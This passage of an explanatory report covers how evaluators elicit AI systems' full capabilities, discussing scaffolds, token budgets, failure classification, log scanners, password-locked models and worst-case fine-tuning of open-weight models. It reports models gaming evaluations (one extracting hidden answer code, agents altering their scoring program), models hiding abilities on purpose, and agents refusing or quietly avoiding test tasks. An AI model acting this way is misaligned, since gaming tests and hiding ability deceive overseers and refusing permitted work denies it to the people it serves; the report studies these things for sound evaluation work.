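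McFadyen and colleagues ran a similar check by counting only the first or last answer in runs where the model did not know whether it was right. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Which score matters for a safety claim depends on the task, because an attacker who can test each answer by running it benefits from every attempt, while one who can't tell good advice from bad benefits much less.

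### What testers tell the system

The wording around a task can give a system information it lacks. McFadyen and colleagues tested the same models on the same tasks with and without feedback. In half of the runs, they replied to each answer with only "Your answer has been saved". In the other half, they told the model whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, gave it a partial score.

On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 9.3 percentage points without this feedback and 25.2 with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 12.7 points without it and 16.0 with it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded.

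Feedback helps because a model told that its answer is wrong can try again. But part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from guessing. Runs with feedback needed about 13 answers to reach 90% of their improvement, and most of those were short attempts. Outside a test, nobody could give this feedback on an unsolved question, because nobody has the answer key. It is more realistic for programming, where the system can run its code to see whether it works.

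When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. It believes that the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often models cheat. Counting a cheating run as a success overstates the ability the task was meant to measure, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model did not attempt the task as intended. Testers could change the prompt to rule out the shortcut and run the task again.

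The amount of reasoning before each step is another setting. McFadyen and colleagues used high reasoning effort throughout ("xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's) and allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call to the model, where accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. They cite research by Gema and colleagues (2025) showing that longer reasoning can make results worse. Because McFadyen and colleagues did not vary this setting or the prompts for any model, the gains they measured don't include anything that worked examples, better wording or a different amount of reasoning might add.

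### Scaffolds, memory and tools

In *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI researchers D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues (2025) used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, to measure the effect of whole scaffolds across several years of models. They compared the strongest model of each period in a simple ReAct scaffold with the strongest agent that outside developers had built.

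The best scaffolds helped most in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. With a basic scaffold, even the newest models did not match the previous generation's best agents. Testing only with a basic scaffold would have missed performance that was already available.

The 40% is the combined effect of everything in those scaffolds and can't be divided between better tools, better planning and more checking. A basic agent's success rate also doesn't show how large the gap is. AISI warned in October 2025 that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks.

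Some of the largest gains come from removing an obstacle. In July 2026, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games, so they reran the benchmark with a scaffold that kept the model's earlier reasoning available and used compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings, while no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

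The model was the same in both cases. In a game like this, a player has to work out the rules by acting and watching what happens, which is hard if the player keeps losing its notes. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but it's difficult to see how a model could solve six levels without being able to, so the official scaffold was limiting the model's score.

A tool can help by giving a system information it lacks or by letting it check its work. D'Cruz and colleagues give an example from biological design. Models with web access could find the material they needed in online databases, even without instructions on where to look, but they still struggled to put it together in the right order.

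McFadyen and colleagues gave their models no tools on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench, so those scores exclude any gain from using a search engine. AISI found that extra computing effort helped most where agents could check their own work, for instance by running code. Withholding a tool may therefore also make extra computing effort look less useful than it is.

### Do newer models need less help?

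By late 2025, the gap in SWE-bench scores between basic and elaborate scaffolds had begun to close. D'Cruz and colleagues suggest that newer models may need less help, but also that the benchmark may have become too easy to separate good scaffolds from basic ones, or that developers may not yet have built scaffolds that suit the latest models.

McFadyen and colleagues found other signs that newer models benefit less from simple aids. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting their budget into ten runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models also tended to gain less from submitting more answers, because they were right more often the first time. These trends cover only six models, and the FrontierMath results come from only twelve problems.

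Larger token budgets, however, became more important. Newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve, but often only after using many more tokens than a typical test allows. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode and made progress that earlier models could not. In this benchmark, from the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

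A developer testing a 2026 model probably gains more from a scaffold that lets the model work for a long time without losing track of its task than from one that restarts it or reminds it to check its answer. The ARC-AGI-3 result fits this, because the two settings that tripled the score both concern what the model can remember.

Long runs are expensive. The full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* consists of five runs on each of 107 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to

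$$5 \times 107 \times 50\ \text{million} = 26.75\ \text{billion tokens}.$$

Statistical modelling can reduce the computing needed for some purposes. Twenty runs that stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But newer models solved tasks that earlier ones had not, and it was hard to predict which ones. Short runs may therefore show that a model is better than the last one without showing whether it can now do the specific task a safety claim rules out.

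### When the model and the configuration change together

Developers often release a new model together with a new scaffold, larger budgets or better tools. Suppose evaluators test two versions of the museum's system and get these results:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% |
| New model | 45% | 70% |

If a new model in a new scaffold scores 30 percentage points higher than an old model in an old scaffold, evaluators who run only those two tests may credit the whole gain to the model. Testing the other two combinations could show that the new model adds only 5 points in the old scaffold and 10 in the new one, while the new scaffold adds 20 points to the old model's score and 25 to the new model's. The 30 points can't be divided in a single correct way, because the new model makes better use of the new scaffold. But the old model could have gained 20 of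 them from the new scaffold alone, so an earlier claim that it could not do the task might have been wrong when it was made.

The charts in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* mark which models reason step by step before they answer, and those models generally score higher. But these models are also newer and were trained differently, so the charts don't show how switching reasoning on or off would change a single model's score.

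METR faced a similar difficulty in January 2026, when it changed both its software tasks and the program that runs its tests. It responded by re-estimating the time horizons of 14 earlier models under the new conditions, and most of the new estimates fell within the uncertainty of the old ones (METR, 2026). It left out another 19 models, some of which were no longer available or would have needed large changes to their scaffold.

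*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November and changed the tasks again. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. Gains from larger budgets on programming tasks, where a system can check its answer, may therefore not carry over to work where it can't.

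McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations by testing every model with the same protocol over the same wide range of budgets. But a claim that a model can't do something depends on testing that model in its own best configuration. The ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard tested all models with one official scaffold, which kept the comparison even but hid much of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

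## How do evaluators draw out a system's best performance?

OpenAI's researchers thought GPT-5.6 Sol's original puzzle score looked too low, which led them to find the two settings that tripled it. Evaluators who want to support a safety claim need a routine for finding out why a system fails, fixing what they can and recording the rest, because they can't count on noticing when a score looks too low.

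METR published a first routine of this kind in March 2024. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It wanted a score that reflects what a model could do with moderate further improvement, without making evaluators do all of that work in advance. It proposed that evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures, and treat the ones that seem easy to fix differently from the rest.

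Other organisations have since refined parts of the routine. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, summarises a checklist that includes a baseline for comparison, a small pilot study, and reports of both techniques that helped and techniques that did not. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft practices for public comment, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft and added detail on elicitation in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That paper's advice mainly concerns tests that a program can grade, and for agents it still refers readers to METR's protocol, among other works.

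### Preparing the system

METR's first step is basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. Developers now train most frontier models to do this before release, but a version taken partway through development may lack some of this training. METR suggests checking that the model is not noticeably worse at these basics than earlier generations of models.

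Next, the evaluators give the model the best scaffold they have. The scaffold should at least let the model reason before acting, use a command line and see the results, and manage tasks too long to take in at once. If there are several scaffolds or fine-tuned versions, the evaluators should run them all and use the strongest, or explain why they expect the ones they picked to do best. In February 2026, METR measured time horizons with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, according to its *Notes*.

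In a companion protocol, METR gives each task a computing budget of at least twice the cost of human labour. If a programmer who charges $60 an hour would need eight hours, the system should get at least $960 worth of computing.

The copy of the model under test can also be faulty. Companies that host a model may limit how much text it can take in, or store its weights at lower precision to save memory. The network advises evaluators to run a few tasks first and compare the results with the developer's published scores. A large difference may mean the copy is degraded.

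### Separating development from testing

Evaluators improve the system on one set of tasks, the development set, and measure it on another, the test set. They look for the most important causes of failure on the development set, try to fix them, and run the tasks again. This may take many rounds.

If evaluators measured the system on the same tasks they used during development, the score would partly reflect what they had learned about those tasks. Suppose several of the museum's development tasks involve tickets sold after midnight, and an engineer adds "check how the program handles midnight" to the prompt. The system now repairs those faults, but the advice won't help it find an error in the price of a child's ticket. A test set with other faults would show how much of the improvement carries over.

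Fitting a system too closely to the development set can also make it worse at other tasks. The museum's system might waste its budget investigating midnight when the fault is elsewhere, and the test would then understate its ability. If the development score is much higher than the test score, METR recommends also testing a version less closely adapted to the development tasks.

The network describes tuning and testing on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets:

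| Set | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Trying things by hand and watching how the model behaves |
| Tuning | 70–80% of tasks | Improving prompts, settings and other choices |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of tasks | The final score only |

These percentages are a rule of thumb. To keep 60 tasks for the final score, evaluators would need 200 to 300 tasks in all. With only 40 in all, they would keep 8 to 12 for the final score, and each task would move it by 8 to 13 percentage points. A very large collection does not need such a large share for tuning, because the number of tasks matters more than the percentage.

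### Spurious failures, tradeoffs and real failures

After testing, someone reads every run that scored below the maximum and writes down why. METR then sorts the causes into three types.

| Type | How to recognise it | Examples | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the same fix works for nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds; a bug cuts off the instructions; the model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Repair every case |
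| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one task, but the fix may cause trouble on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; it overuses one tool | Repair it, or make a reasonable attempt on the development set and leave what remains |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Leave it, after a good-faith attempt on the development set |

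The museum's system failed spuriously when it wrote advice about time zones instead of editing the program. METR classes this as "laziness", where a model describes how to do a task instead of doing it, or leaves the rest of the work to someone else. Other spurious failures come from missing general knowledge, such as today's date, which one line in the prompt can supply for every task. If the model lacks a fact that matters only to one task, the failure is real, because no standard line would cover all such facts.

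The pattern of a model's mistakes can also help evaluators tell a bad habit from a lack of ability. If a model always assumes tasks are easier than they are, a reminder or a little training may correct the habit. A model that guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others is probably bad at judging difficulty. METR's rule is that a careful person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure of behaviour.

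METR counts all bugs as spurious failures, but some failures that look like bugs count as tradeoffs. If a browsing tool can't display a particular website and the fix is code for that one site, METR counts the failure as a tradeoff, because evaluators could keep adding special cases until the tool fitted the test. "Real" failures include those that a much better scaffold might prevent, as long as nobody can see an easy way to build one.

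In 2024, METR sorted 152 failed runs by agents based on GPT-4o. It classified 68 (45%) as real failures, 78 (51%) as spurious and 6 as tradeoffs. More than half of the failures were therefore weak evidence of what the model could do. Today's models make different mistakes, so the proportions may have changed a lot.

### Scoring 60 tasks

Suppose a system attempts 60 test tasks once each. It succeeds on 18 and fails on 42. After reading the failures, the evaluators classify 15 as spurious, 9 as tradeoffs and 18 as real. They could report any of three scores:

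| What counts as a success | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the runs that succeeded | 18 | 30% |
| Those runs and the spurious failures | 33 | 55% |
| Those runs, the spurious failures and the tradeoffs | 42 | 70% |

The system achieved 30% in this configuration, with bugs and refusals included. It would achieve an estimated 55% if someone fixed the easy problems, and an estimated 70% if someone could also adapt it to each kind of task. A person who wants help with only one kind of task could adapt the system to it without caring whether performance on other tasks suffers.

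The 55% and 70% figures are judgments, because people have to classify the failures and because a repaired run might still fail. If a second reader decided that five of the 15 spurious failures were real, the middle score would fall from 55% to 47%. When a system refuses at the first step, evaluators don't know whether it could have completed the other twenty.

Evaluators can avoid the second assumption by making the repairs and running the tasks again. Of the 45 runs without a spurious failure, 18 succeeded, or 40%. If the 15 repaired runs succeeded at the same rate, 6 of them would pass, and the score would be

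$$\frac{18 + 6}{60} = 40\%.$$

For tradeoffs, the same reasoning starts with the 36 runs that had neither problem. Half of those succeeded, so 12 of the 24 repaired runs would pass, making the score 50% instead of 70%. These are rough predictions, because the repaired tasks may be easier or harder than the others.

When a run fails for a spurious reason, METR allows evaluators to repair the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The last option takes the least work and gives the highest score. It is a cautious choice for an inability claim because it is more likely to overstate the system's ability than to understate it. If the developer claims that the system can do fewer than half of the tasks, a score of 30% or 40% is consistent with that claim, but 55% is not. With 60 tasks, chance alone makes the 30% score uncertain by about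 12 points in either direction, so the treatment of spurious failures can affect the score more than chance does.

Faults in the tasks can have just as large an effect. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. In nine tasks, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading.

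Removing the faulty tasks, which made up half of the total, raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score is the estimated chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times in a row. These figures imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. However, Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

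### When scores are too high

Elicitation can also make a system look more capable than it is, most simply when evaluators rerun only the failed tasks. If each of the 42 failed tasks has a 20% chance of success on a second try, about eight will pass without any repair, and the score will rise from 30% to 44%. The new score fairly measures success within two attempts but overstates the success rate on one.

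An evaluator who repairs a run by hand may also give away part of the solution. For example, the evaluator can repair a run by telling the museum's system to use the code editor, but telling it which line to edit would do part of the task for it.

Models sometimes succeed because they saw the answer in training. METR looks for signs of this, such as long passages copied from existing solutions or high scores from runs with poor reasoning. A program that works at the first attempt is also suspicious if the task normally takes several rounds of debugging. METR does not treat a surprisingly high score alone as sufficient evidence of memorisation, since the model may just be good at the task. If good evidence shows that memorisation raised the score significantly, evaluators exclude the task and recalculate.

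Success rates should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest, so occasional successes on very hard tasks may mean that lucky guesses can pass them. Large swings between runs of the same task, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, are another warning sign. They can also come from ambiguous instructions or crashes, so someone has to read the runs to find the cause.

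Scoring errors can make a system look less capable or more capable than it is. Kirgis and colleagues report that a bug in METR's software tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other agents got undeserved credit through tricks that may be useless outside the test, such as finding answers in blog posts, copying a repair from a later version of the code, or changing the program that scored them.

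Even when a system passes a test without cheating, its solution may be less useful than it seems. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Automatic tests check whether the code works, while maintainers may also care whether others can read and extend it.

Evaluators need to be careful when they remove successes, just as when they repair failures. A developer that wants to show inability could dismiss successes as flukes. To prevent this, METR recommends changing and rerunning a task with a doubtful success only if there is a clear bug or if people who repeat the task now find it much easier than before. If the exclusions and reruns significantly lower the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

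### Checks and the signed report

METR recommends checking the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already well known. If the model scores far below expectations, the problem is more likely to be the tools, the tasks or the elicitation than the model itself. A stricter check uses a password-locked model, which developers train to hide its full ability unless the prompt contains a password.

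An outside reviewer can check how evaluators handled failures by reading the test runs. Evaluators should explain each failure in writing and say why they left it unrepaired, for example because an attempted fix did not work on the development set. The network adds that evaluators should record every change they made during elicitation, why they made it and what effect it had. This record lets others judge whether the final setup was a fair test.

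AISI tries to settle as much as it can before it gets access to the model. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes writing the methods, scoring rules and even a draft report in advance. AISI leaves open the final prompts and settings, which it can't choose until it has tried the model. Deciding the rest early saves time and makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results.

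METR's procedure ends with a report on the results and any warning signs. In it, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the system's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score, and someone later compares their projections with what the system turned out to do.

### Reading thousands of runs

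METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Reading failed runs takes up much of the labour. If a person needs half an hour to read and explain each one, the 42 failures in the example take 21 hours. With ten runs per task and the same failure rate, 420 failures would take 210 hours, more than five working weeks.

Evaluators use other language models to help them read records of runs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a scanner, a program that looks for a particular pattern in these records. In the paper's example, agents scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The researchers read some of the failed runs and found that agents were declining important steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway.

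They first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed many refusals, because models refuse in varied language. They then asked a language model to sort each run into one of four categories:

- The agent made an honest attempt.
- It refused at some point but still made meaningful progress.
- It avoided the task without openly refusing.
- It kept refusing and never tried.

In early trials, the scanner sometimes tried to solve the hacking challenge itself instead of grading the run, so Dubois and colleagues rewrote its instructions. They then checked it against human labels on 400 runs. The scanner got the category right 99% of the time, and its F1 score for telling refusals from other runs was 0.998. The check also revealed agents that gave up after declaring the challenge unsolvable, so the researchers broadened their definition of avoidance.

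Only one researcher supplied the labels, and refusals are relatively easy to recognise. Deciding whether a failure is real or a tradeoff is harder, because the reader has to imagine a fix and predict its effect on other tasks. Dubois and colleagues also note that scanners can miss things in the middle of long texts, and that nobody yet knows how many human labels are needed to validate a scanner.

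Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that using a scanner just moves the problem, since someone then has to evaluate the scanner. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished record is much easier than completing a task over thousands of steps. Scanning also costs less than running more tests, because the scanner reads each record only a few times. Their argument is strongest for spurious failures, which by METR's definition should be easy to recognise without specialist knowledge.

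### Deciding when to stop

There is always another prompt to try, so evaluators need a rule for when to stop. METR requires them to deal with every spurious failure on the development set first. They can then stop once they have addressed all major types of failure, or once they have addressed the five most important causes but new types keep appearing. New types often appear when a system gets further into a task and meets new obstacles.

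METR sums up the aim of this work in one question: could another team "rapidly and predictably" improve the test score? The official scaffold for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games would have failed this standard. But the standard only covers improvements that evaluators could predict. METR does not ask them to rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works. If each strategy had an independent 2% chance of producing a large gain, the chance that at least one would succeed is

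$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

How much elicitation evaluators do should depend on which users the safety claim covers. AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. For a claim about novices, evaluators may need to try only the prompts and tools that novices would use, but for a claim about a well-funded group they need to try much more. In its early account, AISI acknowledged that it was still far from being able to say it had found the most that such a group could achieve.

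Evaluators also have to decide when to stop repeating runs. Suppose a safety claim requires 95% confidence that a score is below some threshold. If the range of plausible scores still includes the threshold, METR recommends that evaluators either run all the tasks again or treat the system as having crossed it. Evaluators who check more than once also need to correct for this, since each check is another chance for the result to fall below the threshold by luck.

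Deadlines often limit the work as well. In the pilot scheme that AISI describes, automated tests take a few days. If the results are concerning or surprising, AISI spends another week or two on elicitation by hand and some testing by experts. The most intensive studies take several weeks. This puts the effort where the first results look worrying, but it also makes the deeper work depend on automated tests, which AISI says give low confidence of showing a system's most advanced abilities. An ability that appears only after careful elicitation by hand could therefore go unnoticed.

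## Can further training reveal abilities that prompting misses?

Evaluators who rely on prompting must find the right words, and they may not guess what holds a model back. Perez and colleagues found in 2022, for example, that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Fine-tuning replaces part of this search by changing the model's weights so that it attempts the task properly, however someone phrases the request. If the museum's system keeps answering repair requests with advice, training it on a few real repairs may correct this faster than rewording the request again.

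### Training on examples and training on rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators collect demonstrations, each of which pairs a task $x$ with a good answer $y$. They then adjust the weights to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to task $x$. For the museum's system, the demonstrations could be old faults together with the engineers' repairs. This method needs good demonstrations, because the model learns to imitate whatever they contain, including mistakes.

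In reinforcement learning, evaluators supply tasks and a way to score answers, but no example answers. The model makes its own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a program that checks the answer, or from a second model trained on human judgements. Many open-ended tasks can't be checked by a program. For tasks that can, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends using one, since the model being trained can learn to exploit errors in the second model's scores.

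Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to reward. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and the training signal for attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ the average score of the group and $\sigma_r$ the spread. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that task. With eight attempts and a 0.1% chance of success on each, fewer than 1% of groups contain a success.

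### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Evaluators rarely know a model's best possible performance, so they can't tell how much of it their training has brought out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not:

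$$D = \{(x,\, y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\, y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

They then fine-tuned each locked model without using the password. Its performance with the password gave them a known target.

| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | What good demonstrations recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (3,837 problems) | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Nearly everything, and most of it often from one example |
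| Mathematics (12,500 problems) | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Nearly everything, and most of it often from one example |
| Explaining mistakes in code (3,726 problems) | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | A large part, with a wide gap remaining |
| Multiple-choice questions (15,439 problems) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Nearly everything, after a few hundred examples |

A single worked solution can change which of two existing behaviours a model uses, even though it can't teach the model mathematics. This explains why so few examples were enough. The multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because each answer is so short that it carries little information and is easy to memorise.

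The gap on explaining mistakes came from a mismatch between the model and its demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues had produced the strong behaviour with a form of reinforcement learning, and the model could not imitate the reference explanations well. Training on demonstrations written by the strong version of the model recovered almost all of the hidden performance on every task. Real evaluators don't have such demonstrations, because they would have to elicit the ability first to get them.

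Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. With 512 demonstrations from a single area of mathematics, the model recovered as much of its ability as with examples from all areas. Transfer between subjects was less consistent in the multiple-choice test. Demonstrations from a subject that Greenblatt and colleagues had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

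Poor demonstrations limited how much hidden ability training could reveal, and adding more of them did not raise that limit. Models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their own hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

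When training used rewards but no good demonstrations, the results depended on how well the locked model performed at the start. One method ran for 50 rounds, and in each round the model made 640 attempts and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and found too few correct solutions to learn from. Training on some mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often led to high performance in fewer steps, so evaluators without expert examples may still benefit from making rough ones.

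*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also used password-locked models. It tested worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), the methods that used fine-tuning generally did better in these tests.

A password lock may be easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. The lock follows one simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour deliberately, so it was probably easy to recover. They tested part of this worry with very small models that applied chains of simple functions to four numbers. Models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. That was still a small number of examples, but this was a toy task.

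### Training a model towards harm before release

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, so a developer that tests only the version it plans to release misses what attackers could turn it into. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained it to develop harmful abilities themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a similar model from scratch.

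The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained the model further in biology, with a web browser and specialist questions, and in cybersecurity, with a browser, a command line and 264 hacking puzzles. For comparison, they tested OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

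| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the rest; similar on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin | Not tested |

Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding browsing. On one set of long questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

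The original model had not refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not improve its results. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It often failed because it managed its time badly or gave up too soon, both general problems for agents. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks.

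For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and several ways of choosing among attempts, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. Making that many attempts might be practical for an attacker working privately on a copy of some software, but would risk detection on a live system.

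Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The biology result is the stronger of the two, because the training clearly worked and the model still did no better than o3 overall. However, they did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training. The cybersecurity result is less reassuring because they used simple scaffolds, and they acknowledge that more elaborate ones had improved performance in other research.

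The comparison with other open-weight models supports a claim about how much danger releasing gpt-oss adds, not a claim that it lacks dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues trained only their own model towards harm, so they probably underestimated what the other models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But a series of releases could each add little danger and together reach a dangerous level, so they recommend considering the absolute level as well.

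In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines reports a similar fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities in its Inkling models, alongside internal and external tests. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends requiring such a study before any open-weight release. It also lists changes besides fine-tuning that an attacker could make, such as editing the weights directly or merging two models.

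### Does training reveal an ability or teach one?

Suppose the museum's system starts repairing faults after training on a hundred past repairs. The training may have stopped it from giving advice instead of fixing the fault, in which case the earlier tests missed an existing ability. Or it may have taught the system how the ticketing program works, in which case the earlier tests may have been accurate for the model before training.

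The amount of training needed helps show whether it revealed an ability or taught it. When a single demonstration restores performance across thousands of mathematics problems, the model almost certainly had the ability already. Further training is closer to teaching when developers have filtered dangerous material out of a model's original training to keep the model from learning it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering selectively reduced the targeted abilities of protein models, but that the protection did not necessarily last under fine-tuning. An ability that returns after such filtering may well come from the new examples.

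Reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because nobody gives the model the answers. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied it using an invented form of arithmetic, so that the model could not rely on familiar sums. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards.

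They taught copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to work forwards, backwards or both ways on problems of two to five steps. All the copies got about 80% of the short problems right. Reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps then produced very different results:

| Strategies the model had learned | Accuracy on longer problems after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 60% |
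| Backwards only | About 50% |
| Both | At least 95% |

The models with both strategies learned which one suited each problem, while those with only one got better at it but did not discover the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore conclude that reinforcement learning selects and improves strategies a model already has. Their evidence comes from one small model and one kind of problem, so longer training of a larger model might still produce a new strategy.

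Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by making old ones more reliable. If a task has $M$ independent steps and the model succeeds at each with probability $q$, its chance of completing the task is $q^M$. For five steps, raising $q$ from 30% to 70% gives

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.24\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.7^5 \approx 16.8\%.$$

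One study trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues treat a model as incapable if it never succeeds in 128 tries. But a model with a 0.24% chance of success per try has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries, and a 91% chance in 1,000. An attacker who can easily check answers could therefore use the ability even before the training, but the training would make a real difference to someone who gets only one try.

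Both teams found that reinforcement learning built on skills the models already had, and they disagree more about what to call this than about what happens in training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) treats component skills as a precondition for learning to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks brought only modest gains when the test required skills the practice had not covered. If evaluators test the steps of a dangerous task separately and find that a model manages each one fairly often but never the whole task, a little training might be enough for it to succeed. That is less likely if the model always fails at one step.

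Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at particular tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that training for higher average performance can improve some skills while weakening others. In earlier work, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised models' success on the first try but reduced the share of problems they solved at least once in many tries. Evaluators should therefore also test the original model.

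### Training without the right answers

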